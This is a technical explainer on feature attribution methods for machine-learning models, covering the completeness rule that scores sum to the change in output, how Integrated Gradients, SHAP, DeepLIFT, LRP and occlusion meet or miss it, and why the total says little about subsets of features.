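# Feature attributions that sum to the change in a model's output, and what they do not say about subsets of features

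## Attributions, baselines and the rule that scores sum to the change in output

A machine-learning model takes a list of numbers, its input features, and returns an output, such as a price, a probability or a score for a label. The features of a photograph are its pixels, and those of a credit application might include income, debts and years in the same job. A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that divides one output of the model among the features of one input. Features credited with raising the output get positive numbers, and those credited with lowering it get negative numbers. One use, described in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), is to show a doctor which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

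A linear model's output is easy to divide among its features. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts put into two investments. An investor who puts 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second ends with 115,000, of which 105,000 comes from the first and 10,000 from the second. Ranking the investments by gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each feature) reverses their order, because an extra unit of money earns far more in the second. Both rankings are right, since the investor can use the gradient to decide where to put the next unit and the attribution to see where her capital came from. In a nonlinear model, there is no longer one obvious way to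 divide the output among the features, and the methods discussed below are rival ways of doing so.

### Absence and the baseline

Crediting a feature with part of a model's output means comparing the output with what it would have been without the feature. Most models cannot accept an input with a feature missing, so the analyst usually chooses a baseline, a reference input whose values count as the absence of each feature. For images it is often a black picture, and for text a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical code. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used zeros for handwritten digits, where zero is the background. For DNA sequences they used the background frequencies of the four letters (0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, C, G and T). They advise asking "what am I interested in measuring differences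 against?"

The scores depend on the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), works through the function x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second has changed. Both results are correct, since each describes the change from a different baseline.

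Removing a feature means setting it to its baseline value and leaving the others unchanged. Some methods instead average the output over many baselines drawn from data, or over the values that the removed features tend to take given the remaining ones. Sarpong and Commey note that these two averages agree only when the features are statistically independent. The definitions are simplest with a single fixed baseline.

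### Definitions and a small example

Let f be the model, x the input, b the baseline and a₁, …, aₙ the attributions of the n features. The delta is the output on the input minus the output on the baseline:

Δ = f(x) − f(b)

For any subset S of the features, write x∖S for the input with the features in S set to their baseline values and the rest kept. The removal effect of S is the resulting fall in output:

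r(S) = f(x) − f(x∖S)

An attribution also makes an implicit forecast of that fall, namely the sum of the scores in S. The subset error is the forecast minus the fact:

e(S) = (sum of aᵢ over all i in S) − r(S)

Completeness is the requirement that the attributions of all features sum to the delta:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = Δ

Removing every feature turns x into b, so the removal effect of the full set equals the delta. Completeness therefore requires zero subset error only for the full set. Shrikumar and colleagues call this rule summation-to-delta, game theorists call it efficiency, and researchers working on SHAP (a family of methods described below) call it local accuracy. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation has a closely related rule called conservation.

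A function of three features is enough to see all of this at work:

f = x1 + 4·x2·x3, at the input (1, 1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0, 0)

Feature 1 contributes on its own. Features 2 and 3 contribute only through their product, so neither contributes anything without the other. Each of the three features can be kept or removed, which gives eight possible subsets.

| Features kept | Features removed | Output | Removal effect |
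|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | none | 5 | 0 |

The delta is 5. Any attribution that satisfies completeness must divide exactly 5 among the three features.

### Why anyone wanted the rule

When scores sum to the change in output, a reader can take each one as a share of that change, in the same units. Suppose a model sets an applicant's insurance premium 300 above the premium for the baseline applicant. If the scores sum to 300, the applicant can read a score of 120 for past claims as 120 of the increase. If they sum to 470, it is hard to tell what the 120 refers to. Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check that the method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". They think it clearly desirable when people use the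 model's output as a number, such as an insurance premium, and not merely to pick the top label. They also recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero. The change is then nearly the output itself, and the reader can ignore the baseline.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives an example of what goes wrong without the rule. A firm buys a good abroad, and its spending is the product of the amount bought, the foreign price and the exchange rate. Between two quarters the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the final values gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate. These sum to 130.5, but the actual rise is 86. If the firm used these figures to set bonuses for its manufacturing and procurement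 departments, it would assign blame for 44.5 of spending that never occurred. Using the average gradient along the straight line between the two quarters instead gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which sum to 86.

Scores that sum correctly can still mislead if they divide the change in the wrong quantity. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a model whose output is a sigmoid of x1 + x2, with a baseline of zeros, where the output is 0.5. At x1 = 50 and x2 = 0, the output is practically 1, and x1 receives the whole change of 0.5. At x1 = x2 = 100, the output is again practically 1, and each feature receives 0.25. Each feature now adds twice as much to the sum as x1 did before, but gets half the score. They therefore prefer to divide the change in the sum that enters the sigmoid, because that sum has no upper limit.

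### Where it came from

The rule comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how the players in a cooperative game should divide their joint earnings, and one of his axioms was that the shares add up to the total. Aumann and Shapley extended the idea in 1974 to games with a continuum of players. Economists applied both versions to cost sharing, where several users of a project must pay for it. There the axiom is called budget balance and requires the charges to equal the cost. Sun and Sundararajan applied these ideas to the attribution of changes in a function, stated the sum rule under the name "completeness" and identified it with budget balance. They worked with functions whose formulas were known exactly, such as a firm's spending, rather than models learned from data.

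Machine learning researchers arrived at the rule in more than one way. Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained single classifications by contributions that sum to the difference between the prediction and an expected output. Sarpong and Commey place this work in the Shapley lineage before SHAP. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) decomposed a classifier's decision pixel by pixel. The first preprint on DeepLIFT, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), imposed "summation to δ" on every unit inside a network as well as on the final output. The published version of DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan) and SHAP all appeared in 2017, each with the sum rule among its stated properties.

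### How each method meets it

Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the change in the feature:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t·(x − b)) dt

The sum rule then follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(t) = f(b + t·(x − b)) be the output at the point a fraction t of the way along the line. By the chain rule, g′(t) is the sum over features of (xᵢ − bᵢ) times the partial derivative at that point. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that g(1) − g(0), which is the delta, equals the sum of the attributions. This requires f to be continuous, with partial derivatives that are well behaved except on a negligible set of points. Sundararajan and colleagues note that networks built from the common components qualify. Any other smooth path from baseline to input gives scores with the same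 total, though the individual scores may differ. In the running example, the line is (t, t, t) and the three partial derivatives along it are 1, 4t and 4t. Their averages are 1, 2 and 2, so the attribution is (1, 2, 2), which sums to 5.

The Shapley value starts from the baseline and switches the features to their input values one at a time. Each feature gets the change in output at the moment of its own switch, its marginal effect, and the method averages this over all n! orders. Write v(S) for the output with the features in S at their input values and the rest at baseline. Collecting the orders in which the same set S comes before feature i gives the usual formula, a sum over all subsets S that do not contain i:

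aᵢ = Σ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

In the running example, switching features on in the order 2, 3, 1 adds 0, then 4, then 1. These changes must sum to v(all) − v(none), which is 5, because each step starts from the output where the last one ended, so the intermediate outputs cancel. The same holds for every order, and therefore for the average over orders. Feature 2 adds 4 in the three orders where it comes after feature 3 and nothing in the other three, so its average is 2. Feature 3 also averages 2, by the same reasoning, and feature 1 always adds 1. The scores are again (1, 2, 2). Sun and Sundararajan's theorem explains why Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree here. For functions consisting entirely of products of distinct variables and terms in a single variable, only one method satisfies their axioms, and Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both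 satisfy them. On other functions, the two can give different scores.

SHAP is the best-known application of Shapley values to models. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat an attribution as a small linear model, φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Local accuracy requires this small model to match f when every z is 1. Since they represent absence by an expectation over data, φ₀ is the model's average output, and the scores sum to the prediction minus that average. They state that only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two further properties: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. They appeal to older results in game theory for this claim but, according to *Mathematically rigorous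 proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), do not prove it.

Kernel SHAP computes the scores by using weighted regression to fit a small linear model to the outputs of f for different combinations of present and absent features. The weight is infinite for two combinations, all features present and none present, so the linear model must match f exactly at those two, and the scores must sum to the difference between them. The model fits the other combinations only as closely as it can.

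DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, works backwards through a neural network to assign contributions. It first runs the baseline and the input through the network and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two. When a unit x feeds into a unit y, the multiplier between them is the contribution of x to the change in y, divided by the change in x. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinear function of a single input, it is the change in output divided by the change in input, which Shrikumar and colleagues call the Rescale rule. Multipliers chain across layers as derivatives do, so the multiplier from x to the network's output is found by multiplying along each route between them and adding the results. A unit's contribution is its change in activation times its multiplier. The contributions to each unit sum to that unit's own change,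 so the total is preserved from layer to layer and the input features' contributions sum to the change in the network's output.

Shrikumar and colleagues show why this matters with a network that saturates. It computes y = 1 − h, where h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). The output is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), but the gradient at the input is zero for both features, so multiplying the gradient by the input would explain none of the change. From baseline to input, 1 − x1 − x2 falls by 2 and h falls by 1, so DeepLIFT assigns that step a multiplier of 1/2. The two minus signs cancel, so each feature gets a score of 1/2, and the scores sum to the change in output, which is 1. Products of two features, such as x2·x3 in the running example, need separate treatment because the Rescale rule covers only functions of one input.

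Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) also works backwards, but it distributes the output rather than the delta. It starts with a relevance of f(x) at the output unit and propagates it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed it in proportion to their weighted activations. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies LRP to text classifiers, states the conservation principle that the relevances in every layer sum to the prediction score. The input relevances therefore sum to f(x), which equals the delta only if the output on the baseline is zero. Ancona and colleagues show that, for a baseline of zeros, it is sufficient that the network has no additive constants (biases) and that each of its nonlinear functions maps zero to zero. Under those conditions, ε-LRP, the common variant they study, coincides with DeepLIFT.

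A single unit that computes x1 + x2 + 1 shows the difference between summing to the output and summing to the change in output. At (1, 1) its output is 3, a change of 2 from its output at the zero baseline. A rule that distributes the whole output among the features gives them 1.5 each and so conserves the 3. If the rule instead assigns a share to the constant, as ε-LRP does in the form Ancona and colleagues analyse, each feature gets 1. Sarpong and Commey list conservation as a property that implies completeness, which is true if "completeness" means summing to the output but needs the extra condition if it means summing to the change.

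Occlusion is not designed to follow the rule. It scores each feature by the effect of removing that feature alone, aᵢ = r({i}). In the running example, the table gives scores of (1, 4, 4), which sum to 9 although the delta is 5. Features 2 and 3 together produce 4, which disappears when either is removed, so occlusion counts it twice. In the saturating network, the sum is too small. Removing either x1 or x2 alone changes nothing, so the scores are (0, 0) although the delta is 1. Each score still correctly gives the effect of removing that one feature. For feature 2 in the running example, that effect is 4, whereas the attribution (1, 2, 2) gives it 2, a subset error of −2.

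### Words with more than one meaning

"Completeness" has at least two other senses in the same literature. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) call a ranking of features complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, and they distinguish this from the sum rule in a footnote. The attribution (1, 2, 2) sums to the delta but leaves features 2 and 3 tied, so a ranking that reports the tie is not complete in their sense. In *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use completeness to mean how well an attribution reveals all the predictive features. In the running example, (5, 0, 0) would satisfy the sum rule but fail to reveal two of the three features that matter.

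"Additivity" also has more than one meaning. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) uses it as another name for local accuracy. Sun and Sundararajan use it for a different axiom, that the attribution for a sum of two functions is the sum of their attributions. A model is additive, at a given input and baseline, when the removal effect of every subset is the sum of its members' single removal effects. The running example is not additive, because features 2 and 3 each have a single removal effect of 4 but their joint removal effect is 4 rather than 8.

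The most confusing term is "sensitivity", which in ordinary technical use often means the size of a gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues define Sensitivity(a) as the requirement that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Completeness implies this, since the one feature that changed must then receive the whole change in output. Their Sensitivity(b) requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on. Sensitivity-n, from Ancona and colleagues, requires the subset error to be zero for every subset of exactly n features. Sensitivity-1 therefore differs from Sensitivity(a), because it requires every score to equal the effect of removing that feature alone, which is what occlusion computes.

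## Checking that the scores add up

Checking completeness takes only two runs of the model, one on the input and one on the baseline. The main thing to get right is that the scores and the delta refer to the same output and baseline.

1. Fix the output that the scores explain. For a classifier, this means choosing a class and then choosing between its probability and its logit, the unbounded score that the model computes before converting scores to probabilities.
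2. Fix the baseline, using the same one as the attribution method.
3. Run the model on the input and on the baseline, and subtract to get the delta.
4. Add up the scores of all features.
5. Subtract the delta from the sum and divide by the absolute value of the delta. The result is the relative gap.

The baseline is easy to get wrong when software fills in a default. Captum, Meta's library of attribution methods for PyTorch, uses zeros if the user supplies no baseline, according to its reference entry *Integrated Gradients*. Many image models expect pixel values with an average colour already subtracted, so zeros represent that average colour, not black. An analyst who computes the delta from a black picture will then find a gap even if the scores are right.

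Step 4 requires the raw scores. Before colouring a heatmap, Bach and colleagues divide every score by the largest absolute score. In the running example, this turns (1, 2, 2) into (0.5, 1, 1), which sums to 2.5 instead of the delta of 5. Captum also has an option to skip the final multiplication by the change in each feature. It then returns average gradients, which generally do not sum to the delta either.

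The size of a gap means little unless it is compared with the delta. A Captum tutorial, also titled *Integrated Gradients*, prints an error of 0.00014 for a small classifier and 0.0057 for a function of two inputs, about forty times as much. But the classifier's scores sum to about −0.063 and the function's to about 2, so the relative gaps are similar, at roughly 0.2% and 0.3%. When large positive and negative scores nearly cancel, the delta is close to zero and a harmless rounding error produces a large relative gap. In that case, dividing the gap by the sum of the absolute scores is more informative.

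### Logits and probabilities

Suppose the running example computes the logit z of a yes-or-no classifier, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns into a probability. The baseline has a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.5. The input has a logit of 5 and a probability of 0.993. The attribution (1, 2, 2) sums to 5, so it passes the check for the logit, but it fails the check for the probability, which rises by only 0.493.

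Converting the logit scores to changes in probability one at a time gives the wrong total. Starting from the baseline, logits of 1, 2 and 2 would separately raise the probability by 0.231, 0.381 and 0.381, which add up to 0.993, about twice the actual rise. Scaling the three logit scores by a common factor gives the right total, with scores of 0.099, 0.197 and 0.197, but Integrated Gradients applied directly to the probability gives 0.140, 0.177 and 0.177. Feature 1 gets 28% of the total instead of 20% because the logistic function is steepest near the baseline, where feature 1 accounts for more of the rise in the logit. An analyst who wants to divide the change in probability among the features has to compute the attributions for the probability directly.

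Sarpong and Commey take the logit as the output to be explained when a model has several classes. Software for tree models often does the same. DataRobot's *SHAP reference*, part of the documentation for a commercial modelling platform, gives the rule for its classifiers as

sum of SHAP values = logit(p) − logit(p₀)

where p is the prediction and p₀ is the average prediction on the training data. The same documentation lists other steps that can upset a naive comparison. A model may add an offset before the logistic function, multiply by an exposure after it, or cap its predictions.

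The scores and the delta also need the same starting value, because the logit of an average probability is not the average of the logits. Take two background inputs with logits of 0 and 5. Their average logit is 2.5, but their average probability is 0.747, which has a logit of only 1.08. If the scores start from one of these values and the delta starts from the other, the sum of the scores will differ from the delta by 1.42.

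### Too few steps in Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients requires an integral, which software approximates by evaluating the gradient at a limited number of points between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. They advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, and to add steps if the two disagree.

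Their formula averages the gradient at the points 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1, where m is the number of steps. In the running example, the gradient for each of features 2 and 3 is 4t, and its average over these points is 2 + 2/m instead of 2. Feature 1 has a constant gradient, so its score has no error. The scores therefore sum to 5 + 4/m instead of 5. The sum is 5.2 with 20 steps (a gap of 4%), 5.08 with 50 and 5.013 with 300. Doubling the steps halves the gap, which suggests that a gap that shrinks as the steps increase comes from the integration, while one that doesn't shrink probably comes from a mismatched output or baseline.

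By default, Captum uses 50 steps placed by Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which chooses points and weights so that k points integrate any polynomial of degree up to 2k − 1 exactly. One point would be enough in the running example. A network's gradients are harder to integrate because they often jump. The tutorial's function of two inputs is ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. On the line from a baseline of zeros to the input (5, 2), the gradient is zero for the first third and constant afterwards. The exact scores are 10/3 and −4/3. With 100 steps, Captum printed 3.3428 and −1.3371. The first is 0.0095 too high and the second 0.0038 too low. These errors partly cancel, so the total is off by only 0.0057. A small gap in the total therefore does not guarantee equally small errors in the individual scores.

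Captum reports the gap for each input as the "convergence delta" (not the delta defined here), but only on request. The package description, PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, recommends more steps when this number is large and notes that some of the library's methods do not return it. Its example shows gaps of less than one millionth, which is what rounding alone would produce.

The acceptable gap depends on the method and the use. In a catalogue of evaluation metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), an exact match is the ideal and the relative deviation is a softer criterion for practical use. A 5% gap is reasonable for a numerical integral if the reader only cares about the largest scores. But with a delta of 5, that gap is 0.25, so a feature's score of 0.1 is too small to support any conclusions. A method that computes its scores exactly should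 leave only rounding error, so even a 1% gap needs an explanation.

### Sampling and mismatched outputs in SHAP

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of features, so most software estimates them by sampling. The sampling method determines whether the error appears in the total. If the software draws an order in which to add the features and takes every feature's marginal effect from that same order, the effects always sum to the delta, however few orders it draws. If it draws a separate order for each feature, they may not. In the running example, features 2 and 3 might each come last in their own draw and be assigned 4, for a total of 9, or each come first and be assigned 0, for a total of 1. Kernel SHAP constrains its estimates to sum to the correct total, so a user can stop sampling far too early and still see a perfect sum.

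Tree SHAP computes exact values for tree models without sampling. According to the SHAP documentation, its check_additivity option tests whether these values add up to the model's output, to catch unforeseen errors. The check runs only when the user explains the margin, the model's raw output before any conversion to a probability. The tree explainer uses the margin by default. A user who explains probabilities instead has to check the sum by hand. Alibi, an explanation library from Seldon, has the same option with the same restriction.

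Since Tree SHAP is exact, a failed check usually means that the explainer and the prediction function are computing different things, or that the software has a bug. Turning off the check removes the error message but doesn't fix the cause. In one GitHub issue, a developer who suspected a bug in SHAP temporarily disabled the check in a project's tests and warned that the values might then be inaccurate.

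### Constants and the stabiliser in LRP

LRP can miss the total without any programming error. Let R be the relevance that a unit divides among its inputs, b the unit's additive constant, and z the sum of its weighted activations and b. Bach and colleagues show that under the basic rule the inputs together receive

R · (1 − b/z)

The constant b absorbs the rest of the relevance, or adds relevance if it is negative. For example, z is 1 for ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 1). Each feature's weighted activation equals z, so each feature receives the whole output and the scores sum to 2, but the output and its change from a baseline of zeros are both 1.

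A second loss comes from the stabiliser, a small number ε that the method adds to z (or subtracts from it when z is negative) to keep the scores from becoming very large when z is close to zero. For positive z, the inputs then receive R · (1 − (b + ε)/(z + ε)) in total. For the unit x1 + x2 + 1 at (1, 1), setting ε to 0.1 lowers each feature's score from 1 to 0.968, setting it to 1 lowers the score to 0.75, and a very large ε lowers it almost to 0.

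The analyst can separate the two losses by reducing ε, which removes the part of the gap due to the stabiliser and leaves the part due to the constants. Bach and colleagues allow the analyst to spread the constants' share over the inputs, which restores the total. They also offer a rule that treats positive and negative activations separately and needs no stabiliser, although constants still absorb relevance. A gap in LRP may therefore measure only how much of the output the method has assigned to constants, and the analyst has to decide whether to assign that part to the features instead.

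### DeepLIFT and products

Some networks multiply one internal signal by another. The best-known examples are LSTMs, recurrent networks in which "gates" scale signals up or down. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT gave meaningless results on such networks and no longer satisfied completeness. They name a small function for which it fails but do not work out the numbers:

h = ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2)

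At the input (3, 2) with a baseline of (0, 0), both factors rise from 0 to 2, so the output rises from 0 to 4. This formulation of DeepLIFT applies the Rescale rule to each ReLU and uses ordinary gradients for everything else. The first ReLU's input rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The gradient of the product with respect to the first factor is the second factor, which is 2 at this input. The score of x1 is therefore 3 · 2/3 · 2 = 4. The second ReLU has a multiplier of 1, so the score of x2 is 2 · 1 · 2 = 4. The scores sum to 8, twice the change in the output.

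The error comes from the product. Its gradient with respect to each factor is the other factor's final value, so the method assigns the full rise of 4 to each factor. Integrated Gradients follows the line (3t, 2t), on which the output stays at zero until t = 1/3. From t = 1/3 to t = 1, the gradient with respect to x1 is 2t, which integrates to 8/9, and the gradient with respect to x2 is 3t − 1, which integrates to 2/3. Multiplying these integrals by the changes in x1 and x2, which are 3 and 2, gives scores of 8/3 and 4/3, which sum to 4.

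As of June 2026, Captum's source code contains a fix for products of two changing signals. It credits each factor with the average of two contributions, one calculated with the other factor at its baseline value and one with the other factor at its final value. Here those contributions are 0 and 4 for each factor, so each factor gets 2, and so does each input feature.

| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum | Delta |
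|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT with ordinary gradients for products | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT with Captum's rule for products | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8/3 | 4/3 | 4 | 4 |

Users with an older copy of the library can run this function as a test. DeepLIFT has no step count to increase, so a large gap suggests that the model uses an operation its rules do not cover. Captum's *DeepLift* reference entry says that the software supports a limited number of nonlinear functions and cannot reach the components inside PyTorch's built-in LSTMs. It also says that the scores are not guaranteed to sum to the change in output if the user supplies a custom formula for the final scores.

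### What a pass proves

Passing the check shows that the scores sum to the delta for one output and one baseline. It is weak evidence that the individual scores are right, because it is easy to find scores with the right sum. In the running example, dividing the delta equally gives each feature 5/3, which passes without using any information about what the features do. Occlusion's scores of (1, 4, 4) fail, but multiplying them all by 5/9 makes them pass.

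The check is even less useful for comparing methods that have completeness built in. Integrated Gradients and Captum's newer version of DeepLIFT both pass the check on the function h, though one gives x1 twice as much credit as x2 and the other gives them equal credit. SHAP offers a fast approximation for trees that uses only one order of the features. According to its documentation, this places too much weight on the lower splits of a tree. Any single order still produces the correct total. In the running example, the order 1, 2, 3 gives (1, 0, 4) and the order 3, 2, 1 gives (1, 4, 0).

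Bach and colleagues warned in the paper that introduced LRP that a decomposition can conserve the total without being unique or meaningful. Their example is a model that adds up a constant b and one term per feature, so that f(x) = b + c₁ + … + cₙ, where each term c depends on only one feature. They define the relevance of feature i as

Rᵢ = f(x) · |cᵢ| / (|c₁| + … + |cₙ|)

The fractions sum to 1, so the relevances sum to f(x). But no fraction is negative, so no relevance can have the opposite sign to the prediction. Let b = 0, c₁ = 3 and c₂ = −1. The prediction is 2, and the relevances are 1.5 and 0.5. The second feature lowers the output by 1 but gets a positive score. If c₂ were −4, the prediction would be −1 and the first feature, which still raises the output by 3, would get a score of −3/7. Bach and colleagues point out that in many classification problems it is unrealistic to treat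 every input as evidence for the classifier's decision.

They prefer Rᵢ = b/n + cᵢ, which also conserves the total and gives the sensible scores 3 and −1 when b = 0. But these scores still depend on the constant b. With b = 4, the prediction is 6 and the scores are 5 and 1, so the second feature again gets a positive score even though it lowers the output. Both sets of scores sum to the prediction. Removing the second feature by setting its term to zero would reveal the mistake, because the output would rise from 6 to 7.

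## What the total leaves undetermined

Completeness is a single equation, but an attribution for N features has N scores. An analyst could choose any N − 1 of them freely and set the last one to make the sum correct. In the running example, (1, 2, 2), (5, 0, 0) and (100, −95, 0) all sum to the delta of 5.

To predict the effect of removing any subset of features, the scores in each nonempty subset S must sum to its removal effect r(S). That makes 2^N − 1 equations, or 7 for three features and 1,048,575 for 20, and completeness is only the one for the full set. N scores can satisfy all of these equations only if the effect of removing each subset equals the sum of the effects of removing its features individually. Ancona and colleagues describe the problem as a shortage of degrees of freedom, because one number per feature cannot record how features interact.

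In the running example, two complete attributions make very different forecasts for the seven subsets:

| Features removed | Removal effect | Forecast of (1, 2, 2) | Error | Forecast of (5, 0, 0) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 5 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 5 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
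| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The attribution (5, 0, 0) assigns the whole change to the feature that contributes least, yet it is exact on three of the seven subsets, as many as (1, 2, 2). Its errors on the other four are larger, but the total doesn't show this because both attributions sum to 5.

### All of three features, or any one of them

A safe with three locks opens only if all three keys are present. A door that accepts any of three keys opens if at least one is present. Let each feature be 1 if its key is present and 0 if it is absent, with all keys absent as the baseline:

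AND = x1·x2·x3

OR = 1 − (1 − x1)·(1 − x2)·(1 − x3)

AND and OR both output 1 when all three features are present and 0 at the baseline. The three features play identical roles in each function, so the Shapley value of each feature is 1/3 in both cases. Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions, because on the line (t, t, t) each partial derivative is t² for AND and (1 − t)² for OR, and both average 1/3 as t goes from 0 to 1.

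| Keys removed | Fall in output, AND | Fall in output, OR | Forecast from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If one key is lost, the safe can no longer be opened, but the door still can. The scores are the same for both, so you can't tell from them which situation applies. They understate the effect of losing a key to the safe and overstate the effect of losing a key to the door.

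*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) includes a two-player version of the OR case in a proposition titled "Shapley value cannot detect redundancy". The players are whole models instead of features. The two models always give the same response, so either one is redundant while the other remains, but each still has a Shapley value of 1/2.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) contains a counterpart to the AND case. If a model f multiplies d statistically independent features that each average zero, every feature's Shapley value is f(x)/d, whatever the feature's own value. The same holds for x1·x2·x3 with a fixed baseline of zeros. At the input (10, 1, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/3, because the product is zero unless all three features have their input values.

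### Exactness at one subset size

Sensitivity-n requires the attributions of every subset of exactly n features to sum to the change in output when those features are removed. Completeness is the case n = N, where N is the total number of features. It is the loosest case, since at most one set of attributions can satisfy Sensitivity-n for any given n from 1 to N − 1.

To see why, take two features i and j, and let T be a set of n − 1 other features. Sensitivity-n applies both to T with i added and to T with j added:

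aᵢ + (sum of scores in T) = r(T ∪ {i})

aⱼ + (sum of scores in T) = r(T ∪ {j})

Subtracting one line from the other removes T's scores:

aᵢ − aⱼ = r(T ∪ {i}) − r(T ∪ {j})

The removal effects therefore determine the difference between any two scores. Given all the differences, the sum of the scores over any one subset of n features determines every score. The argument works only if there is at least one feature outside the subset to exchange for one inside it. When n = N, no features are left outside, which is why completeness allows so many different sets of scores.

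For most models and most values of n, no attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n, because swapping one removed feature for another would have to change the effect of the removal by the same amount, whichever other features were removed. With 20 features and n = 10, the 20 scores would have to satisfy 184,756 equations, one for each subset of 10 features.

The running example is small enough for each subset size to have a solution, but the solutions conflict. Sensitivity-1 requires the single removal effects, (1, 4, 4). Sensitivity-2 requires a₁ + a₂ = 5, a₁ + a₃ = 5 and a₂ + a₃ = 4, and only (3, 2, 2) meets all three. These attributions sum to 9 and 7, while completeness requires 5. An attribution can therefore match all the single-feature effects, all the pair effects or the total, but only one of the three.

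### Models on which every subset comes out right

According to Ancona and colleagues, this conflict disappears when the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task in question. Under their Proposition 4, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, and occlusion all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if this condition holds. In that case all five methods give the same scores.

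The "if" part holds because, in a weighted sum of features with a baseline of zeros, each method scores a feature by its weight times its value. Removing a subset of features therefore subtracts exactly the sum of their scores from the output.

The "only if" part applies to the five methods together, so a single method can still be right for every subset when the model is not linear. Take x1² + x2² at the input (3, 2), again with a baseline of zeros. Removing the first feature lowers the output by 9, removing the second lowers it by 4, and removing both lowers it by 13. Occlusion, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients all give (9, 4), which is right for every subset. Gradient times input gives (18, 8), so the five methods do not all give correct scores on this model, as the proposition requires.

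For occlusion or the Shapley value alone to be exact, the model only has to be additive at the given input and baseline. Occlusion is then exact by definition, and the Shapley value is exact because a feature's marginal effect is the same whatever order the features are added in.

Integrated Gradients needs more than this, because it also depends on the model's behaviour between the baseline and the input. Consider

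f = x1 + x2 + 6·x1·(1 − x1)·x2

at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. The last term vanishes whenever x1 is 0 or 1, so removing either feature costs 1 and removing both costs 2. Occlusion and the Shapley value give (1, 1). On the straight line between the two points, however, the last term is not zero, and Integrated Gradients gives (0, 2). The total is right and both scores are wrong as forecasts of removal.

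A model does not have to be fully linear for all five methods to be exact. They are all exact on |x1| + |x2| at any input without zeros, because the function is linear between the zero baseline and any one input. Its slopes differ only between inputs with different signs.

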